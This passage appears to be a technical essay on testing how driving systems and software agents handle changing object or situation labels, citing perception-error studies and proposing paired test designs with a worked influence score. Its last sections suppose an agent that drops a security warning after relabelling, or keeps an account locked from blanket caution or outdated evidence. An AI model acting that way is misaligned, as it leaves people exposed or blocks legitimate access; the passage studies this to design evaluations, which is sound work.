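Injecting random hardware faults is a poor way to produce test sequences in which an object's label keeps changing. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), faults in a graphics processor rarely caused misclassifications. Only 2% of those misclassifications lasted more than one frame, and none of them affected the commands to the car.

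Researchers have done closely related tests by altering what perception reports to the rest of the system. A perception error model, as *CoPEM* (2022) describes it, takes the true state of a simulated world and returns a version in which some objects are missing or in the wrong place. An early study, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), focused on errors in detecting other road users. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a model by Piazzoni and colleagues that produces errors in the class of road users as well as their position, depending on the weather.

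Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection where five other vehicles had the right of way. In 9,661 of them, they injected one of six kinds of error between perception and control, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Missed vehicles, blind regions, imaginary vehicles, rotated positions and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Misjudged distances brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds.

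Nascimento and colleagues mention that a system might mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist or a vehicle, but none of their six errors changes only the label. Their control software receives only the coordinates of the other vehicles, so a label change would have had no effect. The proposed test needs a system in which labels reach the tracker or the forecast.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) offers a useful way to organize the runs. Each injected error has a target variable, a size, a trigger and a duration, and the researchers repeated every configuration ten times. In a label test, the target is the class, and the choice of wrong label replaces the size.

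The errors should also be realistic. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the mistakes of modern object detectors, because simpler error models missed some of the ways detectors fail. The imitated mistakes raised a learned planner's collision rate by up to 85%. That figure covers perception errors in general, so it doesn't show how much harm label changes cause.

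The test works less well on a jointly trained network, which may have no separate label to edit. A tester could instead alter the sensor data so that the woman's bicycle is visible in some frames and hidden in others, without moving her. That would change the evidence as well as the label, so it would be harder to tell which one caused a difference in the results.

### Cases in which a reset is right

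The test also needs scenes in which the detections switch from one object to another. A system that never discarded history would pass every test described so far, but it would give a pedestrian the velocity of a van if the tracker confused the two.

| Scene | Correct response | Software that resets on every label change | Software that never resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same woman, label stays | Keep history | Right | Right |
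| Same woman, label changes | Keep history | Wrong | Right |
| Track jumps from one pedestrian to another | Discard history | Wrong | Wrong |
| Track jumps from a van to a pedestrian | Discard history | Right | Wrong |

Each simple rule is right in two of the four scenes. To get all four right, the software has to use evidence other than the label, such as position and size.

A useful fifth case is a cyclist who dismounts. The software should keep the cyclist's positions but increase the uncertainty of its velocity estimate, so the tester should check both the estimate and its uncertainty.

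The tester should report how often the system wrongly discards a history separately from how often it wrongly keeps one. A combined score would depend mostly on the proportion of test scenes in which the history should be kept.

### Paired tests for software agents

A similar test would show whether a software agent drops warnings when it relabels a situation. In the billing server example, an agent saw suspicious logins, a changed firewall rule and the signature of a load test. Two groups of runs could receive this evidence in the same order. The record would contain the labels "intrusion", "misconfiguration" and finally "test traffic" in one group, but only "test traffic", added at the end, in the other. The tester would check whether the agent kept the account locked and sent the security team its report.

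The intermediate labels also make the record longer, so the other group needs the same amount of neutral text at the same points.

An agent may also lock accounts out of general caution, with no regard to the logins. To separate the two, the tester can repeat both groups with ordinary logins in place of the suspicious ones. The influence of the warning is then

influence = P(account stays locked | suspicious logins) − P(account stays locked | ordinary logins).

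Suppose that without relabelling, the agent keeps the account locked in 95% of runs with suspicious logins and 10% of runs with ordinary ones. The influence of the login history is the difference, 0.85. If relabelling lowers the 95% to 60% and leaves the 10% unchanged, the influence falls to 0.50, a drop of about two-fifths. The score counts only what the agent does, so mentioning the logins in its summary doesn't raise the score if the agent unlocks the account anyway.

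The closest published method is the reshuffling test that Chang and colleagues used on driving assistants. They define a flip rate, the probability that reshuffling the options changes the model's preferred answer. They note that a model may give different answers to the same question because it is guessing. An agent test has the same problem, so the tester must run each version many times.

If the share of locked accounts falls from 90% to 70% with ten runs per version, the drop could easily be chance, because the typical error in the difference is about 17 percentage points. With 100 runs per version, the typical error is about 5 points, so the same drop would be clear.

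This test should also include runs in which the evidence proves that the logins had an innocent explanation. The agent should then unlock the account. If it keeps the account locked, it is acting on an outdated warning.

The same runs could test a persistent evidence log. If the log works, relabelling should no longer reduce the influence of the suspicious logins, and the agent should still unlock the account when the proof arrives.
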